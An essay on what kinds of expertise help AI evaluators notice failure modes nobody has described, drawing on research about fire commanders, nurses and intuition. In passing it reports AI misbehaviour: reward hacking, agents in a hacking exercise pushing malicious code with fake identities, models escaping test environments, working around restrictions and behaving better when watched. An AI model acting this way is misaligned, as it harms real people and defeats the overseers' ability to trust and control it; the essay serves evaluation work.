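# What kind of expertise lets evaluators recognize unprecedented AI failure modes

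## The evaluator's problem: noticing a failure nobody has described

Evaluators test AI models, and products built on them, to find out what these systems can do, how they behave and what could go wrong. Much of their work concerns dangers that somebody has already described, such as a chatbot helping a user build a weapon or being hijacked by an instruction hidden in an email. Each of these is a failure mode, a distinct way a system goes wrong rather than a single incident.

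Evaluators increasingly also have to catch failure modes that have no name and no earlier case. Nobody can write a test for such a failure in advance, so catching one depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong. It is an open question who is good at this and what they know that others don't, and the answer matters for how evaluation teams hire and train people.

### Who evaluators are and what they do

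Many evaluators work for the companies that build the models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a long document of test results with each major release. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, experts read "hundreds or thousands" of records of the model at work and spent over a hundred hours looking for signs of unwanted goals or behavior.

Others work for independent organisations such as METR, which has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Governments also employ evaluators, including those at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of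 them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

Demand for outside evaluators is growing. Six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But Krywko reported in September that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

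The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare one model with another. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Their successful attacks can also be used to build benchmarks. The security company Gray Swan, for example, runs public competitions in which people invent attacks on AI models, and it has turned 1,804 of the attacks that worked across several models into a benchmark. In open-ended testing, the tester explores without fixed questions or a set score and follows up whatever looks odd. Alignment auditing means investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, sometimes by measuring activity inside the network. Researchers have begun to test the auditing methods themselves, and *AuditBench* (2026) does this using models whose hidden behaviours are already known.

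Evaluators also read transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one run: the instruction, the model's messages, the commands it gave to other software and what came back. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* shows why this is useful. The institute ran agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) on 71 hacking exercises, which produced 6,390 attempts, many with transcripts as long as a novel. The pass rate measured the share of exercises solved, but not why agents failed. The transcripts showed that one agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and that another had set off its provider's misuse detector in 30%. Several agents gave up on difficult tasks.

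Nobody can read 6,390 novels, so evaluators read a sample and leave the rest to automated screening, which is good at finding what somebody has specified in advance.

### Why a benchmark finds only what its author thought of

Before testing starts, a benchmark's designer decides which situations to put the model in and what counts as a failure. Anything outside those choices doesn't affect the score. Suppose a benchmark consists of 500 harmful requests and counts refusals. A model that refuses all 500 gets full marks even if it flatters users into ruinous decisions in ordinary conversation.

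*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how much their authors knew about the risk beforehand. Of these, 170 (81%) test for predefined risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 look for new variants of risks that researchers partly understand, and five cover problems that other branches of machine learning have documented but safety testers rarely check. Two look for behaviour that nobody foresaw. Only 34% of the benchmarks come with a statement of which risks they leave out.

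The two exceptions show that the limit is not absolute. In one, researchers had language models write the test questions. In the other, they put several models together and watched them interact. Together, such methods have turned up surprises like herding, where models in a group start to follow one another. Searching broadly helps, but somebody still has to look at the results and notice that something in them is strange.

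Security testers know the problem well. Anthropic warned in September 2026 that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", since a model may withstand all of them and still fall to a new one. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, also recommends open-ended runs because nobody can list in advance every way an AI system can fail.

Statistics can put a number on what testing has missed, up to a point. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, start from a problem in ecology: given the animals seen so far, how likely is it that the next one belongs to a new species? The classic estimate, from 1953, is the share of sightings that belong to species seen exactly once. So if 1,000 test sessions contain 12 failure modes that each turned up a single time, the chance that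 the next session brings a new one is about 1.2%. Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper bound that a developer can check after every session, stopping when the bound is low enough, without spoiling the statistical guarantee. The quantity they bound is

$$R_t = P\big(\text{fail}(A_{t+1}) \cdot \text{unseen}(A_{t+1}, H_t) = 1 \mid \text{sessions } 1,\dots,t\big)$$

where $A_{t+1}$ is the output of the next session and $H_t$ is the collection of failures found so far. Both functions take the value 0 or 1, so the product is 1 only when the output contains a failure and that failure is unlike the earlier ones.

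The method's weakness is the function "fail", which relies on a person or program to judge whether an output is a failure. If everyone mistakes a harmful reply for a good one, "fail" returns 0, the count of new failure modes does not change, and the bound keeps falling as testing continues. The method therefore covers only failures that a judge would recognise on sight.

### Three degrees of novelty

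"New" also needs a definition. Li and colleagues offer three rules: a failure is new if it belongs to a category not yet observed, if existing fixes would not deal with it, or if it is different enough from earlier cases. The same failure can be new under one rule but not another. For questions about expertise, it is more useful to ask how much of an evaluator's knowledge still applies. Measured this way, there are three degrees of newness.

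*A new instance of a known failure* has a familiar category and cause, and only its surface form is new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of putting a harmful request into the past tense, which can get it past a model's safety training. An evaluator who has seen other ways around safety training will immediately recognize this as another one.

*A known mechanism in a new setting* is harder to notice, because a familiar cause may produce an unfamiliar result. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task. Sometimes the model finds a way to get the reward without doing what the designers meant, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2026 Anthropic found that some exercises for training a model to operate a computer had accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and that related behaviour then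 appeared in exercises outside the training set. An evaluator who knew reward hacking only from programming tests could easily have treated the guessing as a security problem and never looked at the training.

*A failure with no existing category* has no name, no fix and no understood cause. Clear examples are scarce, because a failure gets a category once somebody describes it. A recent candidate appears in AISI's *Incident Report* on a July 2026 hacking exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The worst-behaved agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new".

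The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, traced the incident to the old problem of reward hacking, which would make it a known mechanism in a new setting. That seems right for the fake identities, which served the agent's task. It fits less well with the contact between agents. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, even though evaluators normally count such runs as separate trials.

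How novel a failure is, then, depends partly on who is looking and how abstractly they describe it. In hindsight, almost any failure resembles something already known, so a fair test of expertise has to use the categories people had at the time.

### Four steps of recognition

Recognising a failure involves four steps: noticing that something is off, not explaining it away, describing and reproducing it, and getting others to act. A person can be good at one step and poor at another. The AISI incident shows all four.

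On 28 July the institute's security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agents' misconduct had begun on 25 July, but nobody had set up monitoring for the exercise itself, so the alert came from general security monitoring. Developers also miss failures. Anthropic wrote in September that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught several recent cases. In one of them, a partner saw Claude Fable 5.1 reading files outside the closed test environment, then checked the earlier Fable 5 and found that it had used the same exploit.

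Some failures may not appear at all when a tester is using the model. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be, and the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The average effect was small, Krywko reported, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person.

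Recognizing a new failure depends partly on not explaining it away. In July, AISI's team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. The team could have dismissed the odd traffic as innocent, since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools and some odd traffic is expected in a hacking exercise. AISI was slower to question its earlier judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk with older models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

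*Describing and reproducing it.* AISI's staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading, and identified 19 distinct actions. They still cannot say how likely the behaviour is under other conditions. Rare behaviours are generally hard to describe and reproduce. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses. The company concedes that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of investigations.

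*Getting others to act.* AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert, then notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and published its account. It had authority over its own tests and a malicious file as evidence. A tester who can offer only a qualitative flag, a report that something seems wrong with no measurement behind it, is in a weaker position. For example, OpenAI released its April 2025 update of GPT-4o even though some testers had said the model felt slightly off.

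### Five candidate kinds of expertise

There are at least five kinds of expertise that might help, and each has an argument behind it.

- Long contact with models. Someone who has read thousands of transcripts knows what ordinary output looks like, so a departure from it should stand out. The worry is that the same person has also grown used to a good deal of strangeness.
- Causal understanding of how models are trained. If you know what the training rewarded, you can guess where the shortcuts will be. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role.
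- Knowledge of the field where harm occurs, such as psychiatry, security or biology. A psychiatrist may hear the start of a manic episode in a conversation that strikes a programmer as merely lively.
- Skill in investigation and testing. This covers the habits of a good detective or experimenter: holding several explanations open, changing one thing at a time, keeping records. None of it is specific to AI.
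- An outsider's view. Outsiders have not absorbed the team's assumptions and have fewer friends to disappoint. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called a proposal to place auditors inside AI companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In the AISI incident, it was a human reviewer outside the institute who refused the malicious code.

One person can have several of these, so their effects are hard to separate in real cases. They may also help at different steps. An outsider might notice a failure quickly but lack the technical knowledge to reproduce it, or the standing to make a company listen.

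### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Stories about people who saw trouble coming are a poor guide to who is good at it, because people who raise false alarms rarely get written about. A fair comparison of testers requires both their hit rate, the share of real problems they flag, and their false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases they flag by mistake. A tester who flags everything has a hit rate of 100% but doesn't help anyone tell real problems from sound cases. Testers who flag more readily usually have higher rates of both hits and false alarms, so a higher hit rate is evidence of expertise only if the false-alarm rate isn't also higher.

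When problems are rare, false alarms outnumber correct detections. Suppose 100 of a million responses contain a real problem. A tester who catches 90% of problems finds 90 of them. If the tester also wrongly flags just 1% of the 999,900 sound responses, that adds 9,999 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A manager could reasonably learn to ignore this tester, but would then miss the 90 real problems too.

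An evaluator's hit rate on unprecedented failures is hard to measure because it depends on how many real problems there were, including those that everybody missed, and nobody knows that number for a released model. Researchers get around this by planting a flaw in a model and counting how many auditors find it. *AuditBench* is an example of this approach. However, a planted flaw is not unprecedented, because somebody has already thought of it.

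## What theories of expertise predict about new failures

Psychologists have several theories of how experts cope with unfamiliar problems, which offer predictions where direct measurement fails. The theories grew out of research on farmers, abacus users, schoolchildren and fire commanders, so applying them to AI evaluators requires an extra step of inference.

An invented case makes these theories easier to compare. An evaluator is reading transcripts of an agent that fixes software bugs. In one run, the agent fixes the bug, passes every test and then, without being asked, writes a file of notes on how the test machine works. In later runs, which should all start from scratch, agents find the file and use it. Suppose evaluators have no category yet for agents that pass information from one run to the next.

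### Routine and adaptive experts

Hatano and Inagaki (1984) distinguished routine experts from adaptive experts in *Two Courses of Expertise*, though later researchers usually cite a 1986 chapter of the same title for the distinction. Routine experts are fast and accurate on familiar problems but inflexible on new ones. Adaptive experts carry out the same procedures well and also understand why the procedures work.

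A person understands a procedure if she can explain why it works, or at least judge which variations would still work, or change it when circumstances change. Conceptual knowledge makes this possible. It is a mental model of the thing the procedure acts on, good enough to predict how that thing will behave in situations she has never met. Without such a model, she can only use trial and error when the procedure reaches its limits.

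Hatano and Inagaki's example of a routine expert is an amateur who grows Saint Paulias in a greenhouse with automatic temperature and humidity control. By following instructions, the gardener can raise the flowers repeatedly without learning what they need. A farmer has to deal with unusual weather and plant disease, and so learns how crops respond. Routine skill can be impressive but very narrow. The best abacus users could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but had an ordinary memory for letters and the names of fruit.

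On this account, a routine evaluator runs the bug-fixing benchmark correctly and reports a perfect score, while an adaptive evaluator also knows that the score is valid only if each run starts from scratch. The notes file threatens that assumption, so it matters to her even though she has never seen one before. Hatano and Inagaki wrote more about solving problems than noticing them, but extending their account to noticing seems fair, because a person is surprised only when she expected something else.

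They tentatively propose three conditions that lead to adaptive expertise. The first is variation in what people work with, which forces them to adjust their methods and see what happens. The second is freedom from pressure for results, since people who need a reward each time seldom risk departing from the standard method. The third is a group that values understanding. AI models vary a lot, since the same prompt can produce different answers and each new model behaves differently. But a test pipeline that reduces every run to pass or fail hides that variation, and release deadlines discourage experiments.

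In *Acquisition of conceptual knowledge and metacognitive belief in the course of expertise*, Hatano (1986) reported that people who became skilled at the abacus, the piano or rearing animals seldom gained conceptual knowledge in the process, contrary to his own earlier prediction. Animals vary about as much as crops do, so variation may not be enough by itself to produce it. Years spent testing models are therefore weak evidence that someone understands them.

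### Efficiency can get in the way

Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005), in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, split expertise into two dimensions. Efficiency is the ability to retrieve the right knowledge quickly and apply it accurately. Innovation is the ability to set aside a ready answer and rearrange one's thinking or surroundings to deal with something new. Routine experts are high only in efficiency, while adaptive experts are high in both.

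Schwartz and colleagues also argue that general problem-solving skills without subject knowledge are too inefficient for the large problems found in real work. If so, a gifted investigator who knows little about language models would struggle to make progress with the notes file, even after finding it suspicious.

Efficient evaluators can miss an anomaly because they quickly read it as something familiar. In slides for a talk, Schwartz warned that people "assimilate to efficient schemas and miss what is new". Programmers often write documentation, so an evaluator who has read many coding transcripts immediately has an innocent explanation for the notes.

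Some experts resist this. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in which historians from outside American history interpreted Abraham Lincoln's decisions. The historians had little knowledge of Lincoln to draw on, but they noticed that their first assumptions came from present-day culture, distrusted them, and looked things up. College students built confidently on the same kind of assumption.

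An ability like this is easy to miss in a test. When fifth-graders and college students had to write a plan for increasing the number of bald eagles in their state, both groups wrote useless plans. The difference in their education showed when a researcher asked what they would like to know. The children asked what eagles eat and how big they are, while the students asked what kinds of ecosystem support eagles and what had harmed them. By the same logic, a hiring exercise that asks a candidate to judge a single transcript measures mostly efficiency. To measure this ability too, the examiner would have to let the candidate ask questions and run further tests.

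Schwartz and colleagues suggest that training should develop both dimensions together, along what they call an "optimal adaptability corridor". They label the corridor hypothetical, and the study they offer for it is far removed from AI evaluation. Children spent three days learning to add fractions. Some used pie pieces, which make the whole easy to see, and others used identical tiles, which made them work out the whole themselves. When children in the pie group performed well on new materials, they relapsed the next day more than half the time. Children in the tile group did so less than 15% of the time.

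### What the studies of adaptive experts found

The distinction between routine and adaptive experts is plausible, but it needs evidence from adults at work. Bohle Carbonell, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2014) looked for that evidence in *How experts deal with novel situations* and found 21 usable studies, ten of them in workplaces and the rest in classrooms or simulations. They conclude that both kinds of expert know about as much, but adaptive experts organise their knowledge more abstractly, so it is less tied to the situations in which they learned it.

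In one simulation, skill at drawing analogies between situations had a correlation of 0.60 with performance on a harder version of the task, accounting for about 36% of the variation in scores. In two workplace studies, past experience of change had correlations of only 0.14 and 0.16 with adaptive performance, or about 2% of the variation. The studies used different measures, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, having lived through many changes seems to help little unless a person has drawn general lessons from them. That would also fit a finding that business consultants, by reasoning from theory, did better than restaurant managers on an unfamiliar restaurant problem.

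Knowledge can hold people back. In an engineering ethics course, students who started with more knowledge made less progress on unfamiliar problems. The researchers blamed years of drill, which had taught these students to identify a problem's type and apply the one method that matched it. These students may also have had less room to improve.

The strength of this evidence depends on what the studies meant by "new", and Bohle Carbonell and colleagues found little agreement about that. None of the articles they reviewed stated how large a change someone must cope with to show adaptive expertise, or at what point an adaptive expert would fail. "New" usually meant a harder simulator level, an exam question outside the syllabus, or change at work as defined in a questionnaire. Nine of the 21 studies relied on ratings by supervisors, colleagues or the participants themselves.

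The degree of novelty matters. In an experiment on fire management, trainees who had learned to watch for exceptions did better than a control group on exceptions like those in the training, but worse on exceptions with no familiar features. An unprecedented AI failure is the second kind of exception. In most of the performance tests, somebody also already knew the right answer, which isn't true of a failure nobody has described. The review draws no causal conclusions because controlled before-and-after experiments were lacking.

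### Recognition-primed decisions: detection without diagnosis

Gary Klein's recognition-primed model is based on a different observation from studying fire commanders, that experienced people often decide well without comparing options. Klein (1993) set out the model in *Decision Making in Action*. In the first stage, the expert recognises a situation as typical of some kind. According to Klein (2008), the stored pattern then supplies the cues that matter, expectations about what will happen next, plausible goals and a typical response. In the second stage, the expert imagines carrying out that response in the current situation. If it would work, she goes ahead. If it has a flaw, she modifies it, and if she can't easily do that, she moves on to the next most plausible response.

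The model easily explains how an evaluator handles a known failure. Suppose she sees an agent edit a test so that its faulty code passes, and recognises this as reward hacking. The edit is the cue. She expects the same trick in other runs, and her goal is to find out how far the scores are wrong. Her typical response is to search every transcript for edited tests. She then imagines doing this and sees that she would miss an agent that had tampered with the program running the tests, so she widens the search.

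An evaluator has no stored pattern for a failure without a category, so none of these four things comes to mind. She can notice it only through the pattern for something else. She has already recognised the run with the notes file as ordinary bug fixing, so she expects it to end once the tests pass. When the agent continues, that broken expectation is her only signal. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), by the training firm ShadowBox Training, gives the next step as reassessing and looking for more information. But none of her stored patterns explains what the notes are for. The RPD model thus predicts that an expert can detect a new failure without being able to diagnose it.

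It also predicts two blind spots. First, evaluators will miss a failure that breaks none of their expectations, however experienced they are. Second, because expectations come from experience, an evaluator whose agents had been writing such notes since her first week would have learned to expect them. Long experience with models should therefore make people good at noticing changes but poor at noticing behavior that was there from the start. A newcomer from ordinary software work might question the notes immediately, but would probably also question dozens of harmless habits that an experienced evaluator rightly ignores.

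### Elaborating, questioning and replacing a frame

The data-frame theory, which Klein published with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman in 2006, describes how people make sense of what they saw after an expectation fails. A frame is a person's working explanation for what they observe. People usually settle on one early, from a few clues. The frame then affects what they notice and count as data, and the data can in turn change the frame.

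Elaborating a frame means adding detail to it. The evaluator who thinks "the agent is documenting its work" reads the notes, finds them tidy and accurate, and feels that they confirm her explanation. Questioning a frame means asking whether a mismatch shows that the explanation is wrong. She might ask why documentation of a bug fix describes the test machine and hardly mentions the bug. People can still preserve the frame by explaining the mismatch away, perhaps by deciding that the model is wordy. Replacing a frame means adopting a different explanation, which changes what counts as evidence. If she suspects that information is leaking between runs, she will check which files each agent opens first, which she had no reason to do before.

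The theory holds that experts and novices reason in much the same way, and that experts have a richer stock of frames. A larger stock gives an evaluator more alternatives to try, but also more ways to explain an anomaly away. When a failure belongs to no known category, none of her frames fits exactly, so she has to build one from parts. Someone who has worked in a biology laboratory knows about contamination between samples, which would be a useful part that most programmers lack.

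The theory does not include a rule for when to give up a frame. Most oddities in transcripts are harmless, and an evaluator who questioned her frame at each of them would never finish a review. The habit of preserving a frame is hard to break partly because doing so is usually the right decision, even though people who explain away the early signs of a disaster look foolish afterward.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

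Suppose an experienced tester reads the notes and feels strongly that something is wrong. A manager has to decide how much weight to give that feeling. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, addresses the general question of how far to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition fails, and Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuition worked, but they found that they mostly agreed.

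"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats skilled intuition as recognition, which depends on two conditions. The environment must be valid, meaning that its cues are reliably linked to outcomes. People must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing largely meet the first condition, because buildings usually give signs before they collapse and infants usually show signs before they become obviously ill. Long-range political forecasting does not, and experienced experts forecast no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

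Confidence can't substitute for these conditions. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew each one. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible value, yet the feeling did not weaken. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how coherent the evidence is, whatever its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence can make people very confident. An evaluator who has read fifty transcripts generated from nearly the same prompt risks becoming overconfident in this way.

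Kahneman and Klein distinguish noticing an anomaly from judging one's own hunches. An expert who senses that a case is not typical is detecting a broken pattern in the outside world, which they count among the marks of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, can tell that a patient fits no familiar category and needs a deliberate search for the diagnosis. But people are poor at telling which of their intuitions come from skill and which from a mental shortcut, because the two feel the same.

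People can also be expert at some parts of their job and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Financial auditors, for example, may be expert with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. This is worrying for AI auditing, because looking for hidden misbehaviour is closer to looking for fraud than to checking invoices.

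Statistical rules are a natural alternative where intuition is weak. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, the rules beat human judges in 63 and lost in 8, with no difference in the other 65. But Kahneman and Klein say that building a rule requires, among other things, a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome and conditions that won't soon make the rule obsolete. The review is a good reason to automate the sorting of known failures, but it gives little help with unprecedented ones because they have no similar cases.

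### Do evaluators meet the two conditions?

Evaluators partly meet the first condition, because many of the cues they learn go out of date when a new model arrives. For instance, an evaluator who had learned to check a model's written reasoning for signs that it had recognised the user would find none in the newer models Transluce tested, and might be falsely reassured. AISI based its judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk on older models, and was still relying on it after newer models had replaced them.

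Other regularities last longer. Training that rewards success still tends to produce shortcuts, such as editing a test or guessing a password. The exploit that a partner caught in Claude Fable 5.1 was already present in Fable 5. Roughly, the causes of failures change more slowly than their surface signs. If that is right, evaluators who know how training shapes a model should keep more of their skill from one generation to the next than those who know only what its output usually looks like. Hatano and Inagaki's theory predicts an advantage for the same evaluators.

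The second condition is harder to meet because evaluators get feedback mainly on what they flag. An evaluator might read 200 transcripts a week and flag four. Colleagues investigate the four, and she learns whether she was right. She hears nothing about the other 196 unless a failure surfaces later, so she regularly learns about her false alarms but rarely about her misses. Over time this should make her more cautious about flagging, whether or not she becomes more accurate. Feedback on misses can also take a long time. People who had tested Fable 5 could learn that they had missed the Fable exploit only after the model's successor was under examination.

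Feedback can sometimes mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself and made his predictions come true. Evaluators face a milder version of this problem when their presence makes a model more cautious, as in Transluce's tests. If that small effect grew, evaluators would gather more and more evidence of good behaviour that occurred only in their presence.

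This suggests treating a tester's hunch as a reason to look further, but not giving it more weight because the tester sounds sure. A sense that a model is "off" depends on knowing how the model normally behaves, so it is worth more from someone who has used that model for months than from someone who started using it last week. Judging whether the odd behaviour is dangerous is a separate skill, which evaluators have had much less chance to learn.

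### Where the theories conflict

The theories disagree most sharply about practice. In Klein's recognition-primed model, every additional case refines the expert's expectations, so experience should help experts catch a larger share of new failures. Schwartz and colleagues would expect the same practice to strengthen ready-made interpretations that explain away an anomaly before anyone questions it. Both effects could be real, and only experiments can show which is larger. The theories also disagree about general investigative skill. The data-frame theory describes questioning a frame as something anyone can do, whereas Schwartz and colleagues doubt that it achieves much without subject knowledge.

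| Theory | Who should notice a failure with no category | What should happen next | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and adaptive expertise | People who know why their tests work | They predict its effects and invent new checks | Doubts that practice alone brings understanding; recognition-primed model needs only stored patterns to notice |
| Efficiency and innovation | People who know the subject and distrust their first reading | They ask better questions and learn as they go | Practice aimed only at speed hides anomalies; recognition-primed model expects practice to expose them |
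| Recognition-primed model | People with long experience of normal behaviour, if the failure breaks an expectation | They look for more information but have no diagnosis | Favours veterans, whom the efficiency theory suspects of explaining too much away |
| Data-frame theory | Anyone who questions a frame when something does not fit | They build a new frame, more easily with varied knowledge | Gives general questioning more credit than the efficiency theory does |
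| Conditions for trustworthy intuition | People who learned stable cues from good feedback | Others investigate, whatever the tester's confidence | Experience without feedback may add only confidence, against a simple reading of the recognition-primed model |

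## Field studies of experts who noticed trouble early

Theory doesn't settle whether long experience helps people notice a new kind of problem or makes them more likely to miss it. Since the 1980s, researchers have looked for evidence among people whose work depends on catching trouble early, mostly by interviewing them about real emergencies. The interviews show in detail what experts notice, but they are much weaker evidence of how often experts are right. Most of the emergencies they cover were also of a familiar kind.

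### How the interviews work

Many experts struggle to explain their own skill, so when asked about it in general terms, they tend to give the official procedure or talk about intuition. In the critical decision method, an interviewer instead asks about one event in detail. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the steps. The interviewer and the expert choose an incident, preferably from the previous three months, and the expert tells the whole story with few interruptions. They then build a timeline and usually a map. Next, the interviewer goes back through the story and asks what the expert saw at each turning point, what she expected to happen next, and what else she or a less experienced colleague might have done. Asking what would have happened if she had not acted can reveal expectations she never put into words.

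The same questions would suit a tester who reports that a model feels "off". An interviewer could ask which reply first bothered her and what she had expected instead, and might learn something that others can check.

Klein and MacGregor look for incidents in which a less experienced person might have failed, although they also collect errors. Interviews about incidents chosen this way can show how experience helped, but they can't test whether it usually helps.

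### Fire commanders

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers who had fought fires for 23 years on average. The officers described 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, and the researchers identified 156 points where a commander could have acted differently. The officer recognised the situation as typical and responded in the typical way at 127 of them (81%), and weighed options against each other at only 18. The recognition-primed model came out of this study.

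The researchers had asked for challenging incidents, so officers could evidently treat even a difficult fire as a familiar type. The clearest exception was a fire at an oil pumping station, which took almost a week to contain. The local officers had never dealt with anything like it and eventually called in consultants. They made 10 of their 22 decisions there (45%) by recognition, compared with 87% at the other incidents. In the other 12, they compared options, usually as a group, or had to invent a response. The slower pace also left more time for discussion, so novelty may not explain the whole drop.

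At another fire, an expert firefighter led his crew into the house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement.

The officer detected trouble without diagnosing it, as the recognition-primed model predicts. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues inferred that the odd combination of heat, quiet and ineffective water had alerted him. Only three of the 156 decisions began with a mismatch of this kind. The officer also lacked only the evidence to identify a basement fire, which is a familiar kind of fire, whereas an evaluator facing an unprecedented failure lacks the category too.

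The percentages are rough. Coding an incident took between three and seven hours, and the team did not formally check whether different coders would classify a given decision the same way. When officers could think of no alternative to what they had done, the interviewers sometimes suggested one. The study examined how officers made decisions but did not measure how often those decisions were right.

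### Nurses who saw infection before the tests did

Premature babies can die quickly from infection, and the early signs are faint. *Critical decision method* (Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, 1993) used interviews to find out how experienced neonatal intensive care nurses spotted infected babies, sometimes before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew, but their accounts of particular babies revealed a range of cues. Kahneman and Klein note that some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

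In one case from this research, an experienced nurse was walking past a baby when she noticed its colour. Its skin was mottled and its belly slightly rounded. She found that a small puncture from a blood test was still bleeding and that the baby's temperature had fallen over four readings in a row. The trainee looking after the baby had seen the temperature fall, but she thought the baby was cold and a little sleepy and had turned up the heat in the incubator. The experienced nurse fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics immediately.

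Much of the skill lay in combining signs. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) describes a bowel disease that kills between 20% and 40% of the infants who develop it. Its early signs may mean little individually, and nurses can easily mistake them for signs of an immature digestive system.

Doctors already had a name, a test and a treatment for infection in newborns. The nurses recognised it sooner, by signs that nobody had written down. Experienced evaluators may have similar unwritten cues for known failures such as reward hacking, and interviews could turn some of those cues into checklists or automated screens. But because the nurses were recognising a known condition, their success is only indirect evidence that anyone would recognise a previously unknown failure.

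### Why small discrepancies don't add up

In 1986, the management researcher David Cowan proposed that people notice a problem once discrepancies accumulate past a threshold. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) compared this model with more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interview projects involving nurses, naval officers, weather forecasters and others. The study also included eight new interviews, five with wildland firefighters and three with surgeons.

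They concluded that the model leaves out the hardest part, which is recognizing a discrepancy before it can count towards a total. The trainee nurse found an explanation for each of the four low temperature readings and responded by adding heat, so she saw no discrepancies to add up. The experienced nurse was already considering infection as a possible explanation, so the readings looked to her like a trend.

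Klein and colleagues speculate that explaining away anomalies can make people harder to persuade. Each explanation commits a person further to the original view, until some piece of evidence suddenly overturns it. They predict that conclusive evidence will have less effect on someone who has already explained away several minor anomalies. For example, an evaluator might find an agent's notes file and decide that the agent is documenting its work. After she has explained ten runs this way, the eleventh may look even more ordinary to her than the first did.

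The prediction still needs an experiment, since the researchers did not code their incidents or count how often anything happened. Their evidence also does not rule out accumulation altogether. In one case, a nurse saw fine tremors in a very premature baby and suspected seizures on the first night, but the doctors disagreed. The tremors grew stronger, and the baby's oxygen level dropped with each one. By the third night she had persuaded a physician to order tests, which found a severe brain bleed. She was suspicious before the evidence grew, but the added evidence probably helped her convince the physician.

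Some of the experts guarded against explaining too much away by deciding in advance how long to give their current view. A wildland firefighter described setting an imaginary egg timer when things were going more slowly than expected, and withdrawing if conditions kept getting worse. A surgeon operating through small incisions gave the team five more minutes to identify a duct before switching to open surgery. The data-frame theory has no rule for when to abandon an explanation, and a deadline is a crude but usable one. An evaluator could decide, for example, to have a colleague look at the transcript if she can't confirm an innocent explanation within an hour.

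### Knowing what normal looks like

In most of these cases, a departure from normal alerted the expert. *Problem detection* treats a sense of what is typical as the baseline for spotting anomalies. That sense often includes knowing how quickly things should change. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander knew that smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were hitting the source. It stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review of eight studies, likewise reports that nurses constantly compare a patient's present state with the previous one.

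A good baseline also lets people notice when an expected event doesn't happen. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American naval commander received a report that Iraq had fired a missile in his general direction. He prepared his defences, but noticed that no other ship was reporting it, though any ship nearby should have detected a real missile. He correctly concluded that the report was probably false. A novice could have read the same messages without realising that any were missing.

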